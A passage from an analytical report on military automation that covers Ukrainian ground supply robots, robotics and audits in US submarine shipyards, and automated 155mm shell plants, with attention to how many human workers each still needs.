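These figures are more reliable than most wartime claims, because units log each mission in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and staff at Brave1, a government defense technology body, verify it. But verified missions also earn units points that they can exchange for equipment. Supply runs began earning points only in September 2025, so some of the later growth may be missions that units would not have recorded before. Depending on how the points work, a unit might also earn more by splitting one load into two trips.

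Official accounts also differ on what the missions were. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat in the August total, but the ministry later described that total as supply and evacuation alone. An army officer told The Insider that supply and evacuation made up 47 percent of all ground-robot missions, while Bidochko puts their share in the 3rd Assault Brigade at about 95 percent.

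Nobody seems to have published the share of front-line supply that robots carry across the whole army. Individual units and sectors have given figures:

- In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, ground robots make up to 90 percent of deliveries, according to Bidochko.
- In the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, they handled 90 percent of logistics operations, according to the Modern War Institute. The Insider gives the same share for only "certain areas" of the Pokrovsk sector.
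- In the Third Army Corps, the share was about 80 percent, according to a battalion commander quoted in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).
- In the brigade of Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi, it was 70 percent, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

Units that publicize their use of supply robots are probably among the heaviest users, since a unit that still carries most of its supplies by hand has little reason to say so. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants robots to do all front-line supply.

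The percentages also cover only the last part of the route. The Termit, a common tracked robot, carries about 200 kilograms (440 pounds). If every mission in October had delivered that much, robots would have moved about 200 metric tons a day along the entire front. Fourteen of the U.S. Army's heavy supply trucks could carry that in one trip. Ukraine's army uses far more supplies than this each day, and vehicles with drivers carry nearly all of them most of the way.

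### One night near Kharkiv

CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, published an account of a supply run by a company of the 92nd Assault Brigade. The company works from a warehouse near the Kharkiv front, and the run went as follows:

1. Soldiers load supplies into a van and pack the robots into a trailer.
2. Ruslan drives them toward the front. He carries a shotgun in case a drone attacks, but usually tries to hide the van under trees.
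3. Once the robot is on the ground, Vitalik steers it and Serhii navigates. They work at night, using trees, towers and roads as landmarks.
4. In less than an hour the robot reaches the position, where soldiers come out of a dugout to unload it.
5. The robot drives back to its starting point.

The company tries to keep people at least five kilometers from the front, so the robot probably drove at least that far. Russian jamming often blocks GPS, and the crews then navigate by video from a small camera drone flying nearby.

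On the way back, the team spotted another of its robots, which had broken down on the road with about 150 kilograms of cargo. They sent out "Mr. Hook," a Termit with a hook welded to it. After several attempts, the driver caught the disabled robot and towed it to the van. Debris in the tracks or a fallen power line can also stop a robot. Robots like Mr. Hook can do some of the recovery work that American trials have neglected, though a person steered this one.

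The robot used a mesh network, in which several radios relay a signal. Its range was about seven kilometers, or up to 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft. The company also uses fiber-optic cable, Wi-Fi bridges and SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, and its robots can switch automatically to whichever link works best.

Crews with only one link have a much harder time. Eugene, the company's commander, once navigated for a unit that relied on Starlink alone. Its robot was bringing back a casualty, and the connection dropped every five meters. The robot took two and a half hours to cover 1.7 kilometers of open road. He thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

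### How long a robot lasts

Supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider. Mines and small attack drones destroy many of them. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

Robots across the whole front must average more than two sorties each, because at that rate Ukraine would have lost more than 15,000 of them in October alone. Even if Ukraine gets all 50,000 robots that Zelensky announced for 2026, about 4,200 a month, each would have to last seven or eight missions on average to keep the fleet from shrinking if missions continued at October's pace. Some last much longer. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said his unit had used one Termit for 18 sorties in a month.

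Independent counts evidently miss most losses, because no photograph or video of them is published. Two websites that tally losses from such images had recorded 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots by April 1, 2026, according to The Insider. The brigade that Vasylchenko mentioned would lose that many in 40 to 100 days.

Ukrainian commanders keep sending robots despite these losses. One wounded soldier was trapped for 33 days, and six robots were destroyed on the way to him before a seventh brought him back alive. The seventh robot hit a mine and drove the last 37 of its 64 kilometers on a damaged wheel.

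A trial could hardly have shown that an army would still find the robots worth having after such losses. Only a war can show that ordinary units, not just test teams with engineers at hand, can keep robots running for months while an enemy adapts.

### Who does the driving

In most missions, a person steers the robot remotely throughout. Bidochko describes the machines as slow. She cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most systems sold as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, and operators make the important decisions. For now, the main technical problem is keeping a stable connection rather than achieving full autonomy, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*.

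At least one unit has used supervised autonomy. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported in late November that a National Guard robot had covered almost 20 kilometers without anyone steering it. The robot followed a map that soldiers had built by scanning the route beforehand, so the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

This method suits supply better than combat because supply robots use the same routes repeatedly. But somebody has to scan each route, and a new shell crater can make the map wrong. The crew was still watching, so this run may not have saved any labor. The method would save labor if one crew could watch several robots. For now, Bidochko writes, each additional drone generally needs another operator.

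If software could finish a run after losing its link, the operator could no longer stop a delivery by refusing to drive, but other people could still stop it. If everyone involved vanished while the National Guard's robot was under way, it might reach the end of its route, but would then sit there with its cargo until its battery ran down. On Cotra's measure, front-line supply in Ukraine has therefore not reached adequacy, the point at which machines alone deliver anything useful.

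### The people behind each robot

The Kharkiv run needed a van driver, a robot driver and a navigator. When GPS fails, a fourth person has to fly the camera drone, and others load and unload the robot. Loading still takes manual work, and Bidochko notes that the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automating it among the near-term priorities.

Repair takes more people. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalions, according to the Modern War Institute. The workshop crews fix damaged robots, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians find a way to jam them. The company near Kharkiv also spends about a week adapting each new robot before its first mission, because factory models cannot cope with conditions there.

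A robot also occupies its crew for a long time. The Termit that made 18 sorties in a month spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per sortie. With a driver and a navigator, that is almost ten person-hours of operating time to deliver at most 200 kilograms.

Whether a supply robot saves labor depends on what it replaces. It takes more labor than a pickup, which could carry several times as much in a fraction of the time with one driver, if it survived the trip. But the robot's crew is small compared with a carrying party, which would need eight soldiers to move 200 kilograms if each could manage 25 on top of weapons and armor, and might walk all night. This may be why Bidochko writes that the fleet "primarily absorbs labor," while RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) finds that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the total number of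 people required. RAND adds that when a robot is destroyed, its operator survives.

Commanders hope for larger personnel savings in the infantry. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who leads the Third Army Corps, has argued that ground robots could reduce the front-line infantry their units need by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80 percent. Reductions that large would take far more robots than Ukraine has. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, which would benefit from the orders, estimates that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would require 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. Neither estimate includes the operators and mechanics the robots would need.

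### When the satellite link fails

Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers through the area that drones can reach, but many early robots had a control range of only two to five kilometers. Many units depend on Starlink because it can cover the whole distance.

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections when they flew fast. SpaceX had restricted Ukraine's accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Units reported cutoffs at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometers per hour. The limit changed from day to day, and Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) and Militarnyi disagree about when it was strictest. Officials described interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*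 (2026). NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reported that some units canceled missions, including troops near Huliaipole in the south.

The limits probably had little direct effect on ground robots, which typically drive at no more than 15 kilometers per hour. October was also their busiest month on record. However, The Straits Times reported that the limits significantly complicated logistics, and a few bad days could go unnoticed in a monthly total. Some of the disruption may have involved the heavy flying drones that deliver nearly all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions.

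A complete cutoff would be much worse, and Ukraine cannot prevent one because an American company, SpaceX, owns the network. Remote control has given a few people at SpaceX or in Washington the ability to halt thousands of deliveries without the consent of any driver or loader in Ukraine. A rule requiring Ukrainian soldiers to operate the robots would not change that.

Russian units went through such a cutoff in February 2026, when unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working, including many that Russian troops had been using. The Insider reports that most Russian robot crews went back to radio and lost the signal whenever a robot entered low ground. Some operators now walk beside their robots with handheld controls, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. Those robots can still carry loads but no longer keep their operators out of danger.

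### Russian supply robots

Russia has at least 32 models of ground robot, and observers have confirmed at least 20 in combat. The Kuryer, a tracked machine much like the Termit, is one of the most widespread. But Russia seems to use robots much less than Ukraine does, and its units still move some supplies on horses. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian research and production center, admitted that Russia's use of robots had declined. He blamed poor communications, bureaucracy and commanders who are afraid of losing an expensive machine. The Insider concludes that some commanders find it easier to risk a soldier than a robot.

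Losses are very uncertain. By April 1, 2026, websites that count photographed wrecks had found at least 71 Russian robots. In November, Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 that year, but its General Staff's separate tally for the entire war since 2022 was 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Counting hits instead of destroyed robots could explain some of the difference, since crews may hit the same robot more than once. If even 3,213 is roughly right, either Russia has used far more robots since the spring or very few of the wrecks were photographed.

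Ukraine also says these losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armored vehicles back on supply runs. Russia can do that because it still has drivers and soldiers who know how to make the deliveries.

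## Contracts and audits: robots in naval shipyards

The US Navy wants submarines about twice as fast as American shipyards are building them, but the yards have no reserve of experienced people and cannot hire enough skilled workers. The Pentagon has spent more than $10 billion since 2018 to strengthen the companies that build submarines, and some of the newest money is for robots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited part of this spending, so outsiders have an independent check on the claims, which they rarely have for battlefield robots.

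### Seventy million hours

The U.S. Navy says that by 2028 industry must be able to deliver one Columbia-class and two Virginia-class submarines every year. Columbia-class boats will carry nuclear missiles, while Virginia-class boats hunt ships and other submarines and can fire cruise missiles at land targets. Only Electric Boat, in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and HII, at its Newport News yard in Virginia, can build either kind.

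Virginia-class production came close to the target for about three years, at almost 1.9 boats a year, but fell after the pandemic. It has run at 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Oakley (2026), testifying to Congress for GAO in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, said the yards were working at a pace of one boat a year in June 2025. Deliveries can differ from the pace of work, and the Navy received two boats that year, both more than three years late.

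Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who took charge of the Navy's submarine programs in 2026, described the shortage in hours of work, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). A basic Virginia-class boat takes about 13 million hours to build, a longer version with more missile tubes takes 18 million, and a Columbia takes 34 million. Building two of the longer Virginias and one Columbia each year therefore takes 70 million hours, the work of 35,000 people at 2,000 hours each. Before 2011 the industry built one basic Virginia a year, so its yearly workload has to grow more than fivefold.

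The Navy estimates that the maritime industry, including ship repair, must hire about 250,000 skilled workers over a decade. Much of that hiring would only replace people who leave. Electric Boat has about 24,000 employees and loses around 10 percent of them a year, so it must hire about 2,400 people a year just to stay the same size.

In Congressional Budget Office testimony, *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs*, Labs (2026) says workforce problems are probably the biggest recent cause of shipbuilding delays. Destroyers and submarines took five or six years to build in the 2000s and now take nine or ten. A generation of experienced workers has retired or soon will, and new recruits can often earn similar wages in less punishing jobs.

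Higher pay is the obvious alternative to robots, and there are signs that it helps yards keep workers. At Ingalls, HII's yard in Mississippi, about 15 percent of workers quit each year before a 2026 union contract raised wages by 18 percent immediately and 40 to 45 percent over five years. Voluntary departures at Electric Boat and at Bath Iron Works, which builds destroyers in Maine, have fallen below 10 percent. But a yard that raises wages can draw workers away from other yards. A company that builds Coast Guard ships told GAO that it lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised its wages with the Navy's help.

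### Why ships are hard to automate

Unlike the forge at Scranton, a yard that finishes one or two submarines a year makes few identical parts, and design changes can make a robot's program useless on the next boat.

Warships are also cramped. In a dense hull, workers have to thread each pipe around whatever is already there. Labs explains that a larger hull lets them run pipes and electrical conduit in straighter lines, and fewer bends mean less labor. A welder can squeeze behind a pump and watch the joint in a mirror, but a robot arm may not fit through the hatch. Navy leaders now say they want future ships to need fewer hours of work. Straighter pipes and fewer design changes would help human workers at least as much as robots.

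Heat causes a different problem because it changes the size and shape of the steel. Molten weld metal shrinks as it cools and pulls the plates on either side of it, so a finished block rarely matches its drawing exactly. A steel plate 10 meters long also grows by about 2.4 millimeters when the sun warms it by 20 degrees Celsius. When two blocks meet, the gap between them may be narrow at one end and wide at the other. Workers then trim, jack and clamp the steel until it fits. A robot that followed the drawing would put some of its weld in the wrong place.

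A yard has to prove that its welds are sound. Before it uses a welding procedure on a Navy ship, it makes and tests sample joints, and each welder or welding machine operator has to pass a test. A robot that welds one kind of joint well may therefore need new tests before the yard can use it on another. Critical submarine parts also come under SUBSAFE, a program the Navy created after USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE requires written evidence that workers used the right material and did the work correctly.

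Robots may have an advantage in keeping those records. *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reported that the Navy was reviewing at least 23 ships for possible faulty welds, although the known bad welds were not on parts that affected safety or operations. A robot that logs its speed, position and current throughout a weld makes a skipped step easier to find, but somebody still has to read the log and be able to trust it.

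### How a welding robot does its job

The details vary, but a robot that can adapt to an imperfect joint usually works like this:

1. Shipfitters bring the parts together, align them and hold them in place with short temporary welds.
2. An operator positions the robot and tells it which joint to weld.
3. A camera or laser scanner measures the joint. Software compares the scan with the drawing and finds where the joint starts, where it ends and how wide the gap is.
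4. The software plans the path of the torch and sets its angle, speed and power. A wider gap needs more metal, so the torch may move more slowly or weave from side to side.
5. As the robot welds, its sensors follow the seam and correct the path when heat moves the plates.
6. Inspectors examine the result. A camera can find flaws on the surface, but hidden cracks and bubbles take ultrasound or X-rays. A qualified person accepts the weld and signs for it, or sends it back for grinding and repair.

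HII and HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, began testing machines of this kind at Ingalls in 2026. The machines recognize the parts, correct the welding position in real time and record process data, according to Naval Today's *HII, HD Hyundai bring intelligent welding to Ingalls shipyard* (2026). Ingalls already has automated lines for flat panels and robots that make bulkheads. The pilot is in the areas where workers join those pieces into larger units, mostly by hand welding. Brian Blanchette, the yard's president, says Ingalls has one of the most advanced automated production lines in American shipbuilding, so manual welding at this stage is probably at least as common at other American yards.

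Electric Boat began cutting steel with "cobots," robots that work alongside people, in 2023 and welding with them in 2024. Raymond Gabriel, a vice president, told reporters that every robot has a human operator, whether it is scanning or welding (Defense One, *Meet the ‘cobots’ that could lower the cost of building submarines*). Workers use the cobots largely to cut and bevel big plates of curved steel. They still do some welding by hand and grind some welds by hand to meet the specifications.

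Gabriel says young welders love the machines. Holding a torch steady for hours is hard on the body, and a worker who can program a cobot and step back might stay in the trade longer. The job still requires a fitter, an operator and an inspector, any of whom could hold up the work. If everyone walked out during a weld, the robot could perhaps finish that seam, but it couldn't go on to the next.

### Two deals worth $900 million

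Two of the main automation deals of 2026 involve almost the same sum, which makes them easy to confuse.

| | Hadrian | Path Robotics and GrayMatter Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Customer | U.S. Navy | HII |
| Sum | $900 million | Up to $900 million over seven years |
| What the money is for | Engineering work for three automated parts factories | Shipbuilding work from a new automated line |
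| Main condition | – | The companies must meet milestones for technology, manufacturing and performance |

Hadrian, a four-year-old manufacturing company, opened the first of its three factories in Cherokee, Alabama, on March 20, 2026. Robots there will weld, machine, assemble, inspect and test submarine components. Hadrian expects to deliver its first products within a year and reach full capacity in two. The other two factories will work on castings, forgings and other critical materials. The whole plan costs $2.4 billion, and the Navy's share comes from the July 2025 reconciliation law.

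Hadrian's goal is to automate 80 percent of the work. If that means 80 percent of the labor hours for each part, one worker could make five times as many parts. Chris Power, the chief executive, talks of making factories "five to 10 times more productive," and a tenfold increase would require automating 90 percent of those hours. These are targets for a factory that had just opened. The factory is expected to employ up to 1,000 people, so it would still depend on human workers even if Hadrian met these targets.

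Power wants processes simple enough for those workers to learn in 30 to 40 days. That would help a Navy short of machinists, but it would also weaken the workers' leverage, much as AI instructions through an earpiece would. If they walked out, Hadrian could train replacements in about a month, provided it had instructors and the machines kept working.

Power also wants to keep idle robots as spare capacity, so that Hadrian can take on unexpected orders without having to "hire or fire people." In a war, that could remove one of the slowest steps in expanding production, if the factory could get enough metal and maintain the robots.

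HII's agreements put more of the risk on the robot companies. According to MarineLink's *Path Robotics, GrayMatter Robotics Sign Production Agreements With HII* (2026), the agreements begin with a development stage. In this stage, the companies and HII must show that robots can weld, grind, blast, paint, assemble and inspect to Navy standards, and then combine these processes into one production line. HII will send the line work only if its cost, schedule and quality are good enough. The line would start with small steel structures and move on to larger units and modules.

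If HII paid the full amount, it would average about $129 million a year, compared with the administration's fiscal 2027 shipbuilding request of more than $65 billion. The deal could still produce better evidence than Hadrian's, because HII has a reason to measure the work before paying for it. A large total paid by 2033 would mean that a shipbuilder kept finding the robots' work worth buying.

In *GrayMatter Develops Advanced Robotics for Future-Proof Shipbuilding*, Burgess (2026) reports that GrayMatter's chief executive, Ariyan Kabir, says the company wants to solve "the human bottleneck problem" and that its technology could make workers 10, 20 or 50 times more productive. A fiftyfold gain would mean removing 98 percent of the labor from a task, which may be possible for grinding a flat bulkhead but is unlikely for building a whole ship.

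A much larger deal followed in October 2026. The weapons maker Anduril and the Navy plan to invest $6.6 billion in submarine parts, including $3.7 billion from Anduril for a new yard in Maryland (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*). Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, describes the planned yard, called Arsenal-2, as "software-defined," a term that doesn't specify how many people will work there.

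These deals are mainly for parts and sections that other yards will join together. That is a sensible place to start, since a factory can bring each piece to a robot in good light and at a convenient height. The deals leave the crowded last stage, when workers run wires and tubing through the hull, mostly unchanged. Electric Boat says production slows at that stage, and that late parts slow it further.

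### Software for the planners

In December 2025 the Navy announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, planning software built on products from the data company Palantir. It collects information from shipyards and suppliers to find bottlenecks and help managers schedule work. In a trial at Electric Boat, it cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to under 10 minutes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, material reviews that had taken weeks took less than an hour.

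The direct saving is tiny compared with the labor of building a submarine. Doing that 160-hour task every week for ten years would take planners about 83,000 hours, or 0.6 percent of the 13 million hours needed to build a basic Virginia-class submarine. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* puts the labor savings from the early trials in the hundreds of hours.

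The indirect saving could be much larger. When a part arrives late, workers have to build around the gap and install the part later, often in a tighter space. If software warned managers of the delay a month earlier, they could move the crew to another job. This would save welding and pipefitting hours without a robot, though the number of hours would depend on how often managers could act on the warning.

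Officials have described Ship OS as giving shipyard workers "software Iron Man suits," according to DefenseScoop. Workers would still weld and fit pipe, but they might come to rely on the software for their next task. Automation is also reaching the paperwork used to prove that a submarine is safe. Gecko Robotics and BPMI announced a partnership in 2025 that could help automate the documents the Navy requires for nuclear submarine components, according to Defense One's *SECNAV*. If software both planned the work and produced the evidence that it was done properly, an inspector's signature would be a much weaker check.

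### South Korean yards

South Korea builds more commercial shipping than any country except China, so its yards are a good place to see what automation can do. Andy Lonsberry, who runs the welding-robot company Path Robotics, visited one that builds up to 40 ships a year. *How Physical AI Will Rebuild America's Maritime Industrial Base* (Lonsberry, 2026) describes a team of workers there joining two hull sections, each 50 feet tall and weighing 100,000 pounds, a job the yard does every day. Lonsberry has a commercial reason to point out where yards lack robots, but his description is consistent with the industry's demand for labor. South Korean shipbuilders have recruited thousands of foreign workers in recent years, including welders, because they could not find enough at home.

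Robots are therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference in speed. Oakley reports that commercial shipbuilders typically deliver large, complex ships about four years after signing a contract, whereas a new kind of Navy ship commonly takes more than a decade. Commercial builders and their customers finish the design before construction begins. The US Navy started building its Constellation-class frigate before the design was complete, and more than three years into construction, one major part of the design was still only 87 percent complete. The Navy canceled four of the six frigates it had ordered.

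A merchant ship is simpler than a submarine, with more open space and far less equipment, so an American yard could not match that pace by copying Korean methods. Still, the comparison suggests that the Navy could try something cheaper than a new robot factory by freezing a design and ordering the same ship every year. Workers would get faster with practice, and the work would be easier to automate afterward because a robot program that worked on one hull would be more likely to work on the next.

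### What $10 billion bought

Robots have been only one use of the money spent on the submarine industry since 2018. The U.S. Navy and the Pentagon have also paid for buildings, training, recruitment, higher wages, new suppliers and moving work to other companies. The Navy counts nearly 800 projects at suppliers in 39 states and says their capacity has risen by more than 2.5 times. A training program in Danville, Virginia, has graduated its first 1,000 students and can now train that many a year. Hiring by the submarine builders rose 41 percent in 2023.

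Submarine production did not rise with it. Navy officials acknowledged in April 2025 that they had not seen the increase they needed and expected.

GAO then tried to find out what individual projects had achieved. For each of the 15 most expensive, it asked for a measurement from before the investment, the result that officials expected, and evidence that they had tracked progress toward it. The Pentagon could produce all three for only a few projects. Officials had described monthly and quarterly reviews, but only three of the files contained any monthly updates and only two had any quarterly reports.

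The files on a $254 million upgrade at a submarine builder included no record of either kind of review. For a $200 million project, Navy officials said they could not provide performance measures or evidence of oversight because a shipbuilder was managing it. They also did not know that another Pentagon office had been paying for some of the same kinds of work. GAO reported that the other office spent more than $150 million on submarine manufacturing technology alone in fiscal 2025.

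Missing records do not prove that the money was wasted. GAO chose these projects for their size, so its findings may not apply to all of the more than 1,300 projects, though the largest ought to have the best records. Labs thinks the spending may be starting to help by producing more parts and reducing the Navy's reliance on single suppliers. It may also have prevented a worse decline after the pandemic. But without a measurement from before each project, the Navy cannot tell these explanations apart, and it will have the same trouble measuring the effect of its robots.

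The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two new recommendations, which were to work out the full cost of reaching its submarine target and to keep consistent records of oversight. Navy officials expect that cost to be significantly higher than they have requested so far, but could not say by how much.

### How many hours do robots save?

A director at Electric Boat told reporters that outfitting for Columbia-class submarines had dropped from 180 days to 65 after the yard adopted cobots. That 64 percent reduction is in elapsed time, not labor, since a yard can finish sooner by adding workers or a night shift without reducing the total hours worked. The claim also seems inconsistent with the yard's own account of its cobots, which it uses largely for cutting and beveling plate, well before most outfitting begins.

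The company also says cobots can save hundreds of labor hours. Whether this matters depends on how often the yard can repeat the savings. If cobots saved 500 hours on each of 2,000 jobs, the total would be a million hours, or about 8 percent of the labor needed to build a basic Virginia-class submarine.

Gaucher's figures of 13, 18 and 34 million hours give the scale of the work at one moment, so they cannot show whether automation is reducing it. A fair test would compare the hours for two boats of the same design, built before and after the robots arrived. It would have to avoid two traps:

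- *Outsourcing.* HII plans to send out more than 2.5 million hours of shipbuilding work in 2026, 30 percent more than in 2025. Those hours disappear from the yard's own total, but people at other companies still work them.
- *Practice.* Suppose that the hours per boat fall by 10 percent each time the number built doubles, with no new machinery. The eighth boat would then need 27 percent fewer hours than the first, and a yard that bought robots along the way might give them the credit.

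To raise Virginia-class production from 1.1 boats a year to two without more hours of labor, the industry would have to cut the hours per boat by 45 percent. If welding took 20 percent of the hours and robots removed three-quarters of that (both figures are invented for illustration), the saving would be 15 percent, a valuable reduction but only a third of what the Navy needs. The rest would have to come from new workers, fewer delays, or robots that can also do the pipefitting and wiring.

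### Jobs, unions and strikes

Power and John Phelan, who was then the Navy secretary, both say that robots are not meant to take workers' jobs. Power said of the shortage, "We have to automate our way out of this problem," but he also says he wants people to run several robots each rather than lose their jobs. Phelan told a manufacturing conference in 2025 that people were afraid of robots but that the aim was "not to replace jobs" and that robots made the work easier.

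Both can be right as long as the yards have more work than they can do. If hours per submarine fell by half and production doubled, the yards would need as many people as before. Phelan's promise would be harder to keep if orders fell, because a yard with robots could let people go and still have machines ready for the next order. He was also speaking to an industry that was trying to recruit workers.

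The unions' recent disputes have been about pay and who gets the work. Ship designers at Bath went on strike in 2026 for higher pay and better benefits. In 2020, about 4,300 members of the Machinists' union there went on strike for two months, largely over the company's use of subcontractors. The AFL-CIO, the union federation that includes the Machinists, has long argued that workers should have a say in how employers introduce new technology.

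Robots could revive the argument about subcontractors. Under HII's agreements, Path and GrayMatter would do the automated work on their own line and HII would buy what they produce. A union member at Newport News might therefore never see a robot take over a colleague's job, but would see more finished steel arrive by truck or barge. A union contract that required a person to operate each machine in the yard would not prevent this. To preserve a human chokepoint, the contract would also have to limit what the company could buy from elsewhere.

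For now, workers could stop submarine production at many points because about 70 percent of the critical suppliers are the only source of what they make. The Navy is paying to develop alternatives.

But stopping construction puts little immediate pressure on anyone who controls the fleet. A submarine that takes ten years to build will not affect a crisis this year, and the 49 attack submarines already in service could keep sailing. Repair crews have more leverage. About a third of the attack submarines are in maintenance or waiting for it, and four government shipyards do nearly all of that work. The workers there are federal employees, so the law forbids them to strike. If they refused to work anyway, the number of submarines ready for sea would start to fall within months.

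New methods are shortening some of those repairs. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard used cold spray, which builds up a worn part by blasting metal powder onto it at high speed, to fix a rod that moves one of USS Virginia's diving planes. The repair kept the boat out of dry dock and saved 30 to 45 days.

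## Production records: automated ammunition plants

Shell making should be among the easiest parts of arms production to automate, because the process is short and repetitive. The Scranton plant turns a steel bar into a shell body in about three days and repeats the same steps more than 10,000 times a month. A submarine, by comparison, can take ten years to build.

Loebach (2010), in *Scranton, PA-More than Just "The Electric City"*, reports that the Scranton plant employed about 1,700 people in the 1960s and fewer than 400 in 2010, and attributes the drop to automation and robotics. By 2023 the plant employed about 300. Automation probably explains only part of the drop, because the plant ran three shifts a day in the 1960s, during the Vietnam War, and two in 2010.

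### Machines and people along the line

Loebach, Stars and Stripes (2023) and the plant's operator, General Dynamics (2021), describe how Scranton makes the bodies. With the filling stage added, the work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Saws cut each bar into pieces of about 110 pounds | Run the crane and saws |
| Heating | A robot loads the furnaces | Choose the furnace and keep it running |
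| Forging | A robot moves each piece through the presses | Change the dies and measure samples |
| Machining | More than 120 lathes shave the metal, and a press forms the nose | Set up the lathes and replace worn tools |
| Heat treatment | Automatic furnaces harden the steel, cool it in oil and reheat it | Maintain the furnaces |
| Inspection and painting | An ultrasonic tester looks for flaws, and spray guns coat the shell | Check every stage and mark rejects |
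| Load, assemble and pack | In new plants, automated lines fill the bodies with explosive | Bring in the bodies, watch the line and read X-rays |

Forging is the most automated metalworking stage. A robot turns each part upside down over a jet of water to flush out flakes that could spoil the next step.

Human inspectors still measure the forged tubes, first at nearly 1,700 degrees and again after four hours of cooling on an underground conveyor. Before the Scranton plant can ship a batch, an Army depot elsewhere in Pennsylvania has to test a sample from it.

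People also switch the presses from one product to another. Without this work, a press could make only the product it was last set up for. Each switch used to take 18 to 24 hours of labor, but new equipment has cut that to between two and four, according to the U.S. Army.

If all the workers left the Scranton plant in the middle of a shift, the presses might still turn out some half-finished shell bodies, but the plant would produce no shells the Army could use.

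### Why safety rules keep people away from explosives

The Scranton plant makes only the metal shell bodies because it is near the city center. If workers filled shells there and something went wrong, "we'd probably take some of downtown with us," Richard Hansen, the Army's representative at the plant, told Stars and Stripes.

A company deciding whether to automate a filling plant has to follow rules about who may be near the explosive, as well as compare the cost of a machine with the cost of the workers it would replace. The Pentagon's basic principle, published on its safety website, DENIX, is to expose the fewest people, for the shortest time, to the smallest amount of explosive that the job requires. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), which carries the full authority of the secretary of defense, sets the binding standards, including those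 for risk assessment, permissible exposures and protective measures. The department's safety manual for ammunition contractors, *DoD Manual 4145.26* (2008), has sections on limits for people and materials and on protective shields.

The principle permits only as many people as a job requires, so the number can fall whenever a machine takes over another step. Once a robot can reliably pour explosive, a plant would find it hard to justify keeping a worker beside the kettle. A rule requiring human operation would keep the number up, and its supporters would have to argue that a check on military power was worth exposing workers to a possible explosion. The regulation allows waivers and exemptions, but few officials would want to sign one for that reason.

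A plant that moves workers away from explosives may still need just as many workers. Suppose twelve people work in a filling building and the company moves ten of them to a control room behind a blast wall. The number exposed falls by 83 percent, but the plant still needs all twelve. The larger effect may come later, because once operators run a line from screens, software could replace them without anyone having to rebuild the line.

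A rule requiring human operators could protect workers by applying to the control room instead of the filling building, but it would have little effect if those operators only watched screens.

### Bodies and finished rounds

Officials and reporters sometimes count shell bodies and sometimes finished rounds, and the two totals can differ by thousands a month.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States could make about 14,400 155mm artillery rounds a month, according to Defense News. By October 2024 it could make an estimated 40,000. The Army's goal was 100,000 by October 2025. The latest official count of output is 36,000 a month, for March 2026. It comes from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), according to Breaking Defense's *Army well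 short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

The inspector general's figure of 36,000 a month is less than the estimate for 2024. It is also hard to reconcile with *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak, 2025), an Army article that says monthly production had nearly quadrupled since 2022, which would put it above 50,000. The higher figures may describe what the plants could make under good conditions. The inspector general had the least reason to exaggerate, so 36,000 is probably the best figure.

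After the invasion, Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 American-supplied shells a day, according to *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026). At that rate, American production in March 2026 would have lasted four and a half days.

Breaking Defense gives the number of shell bodies from each plant:

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
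| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
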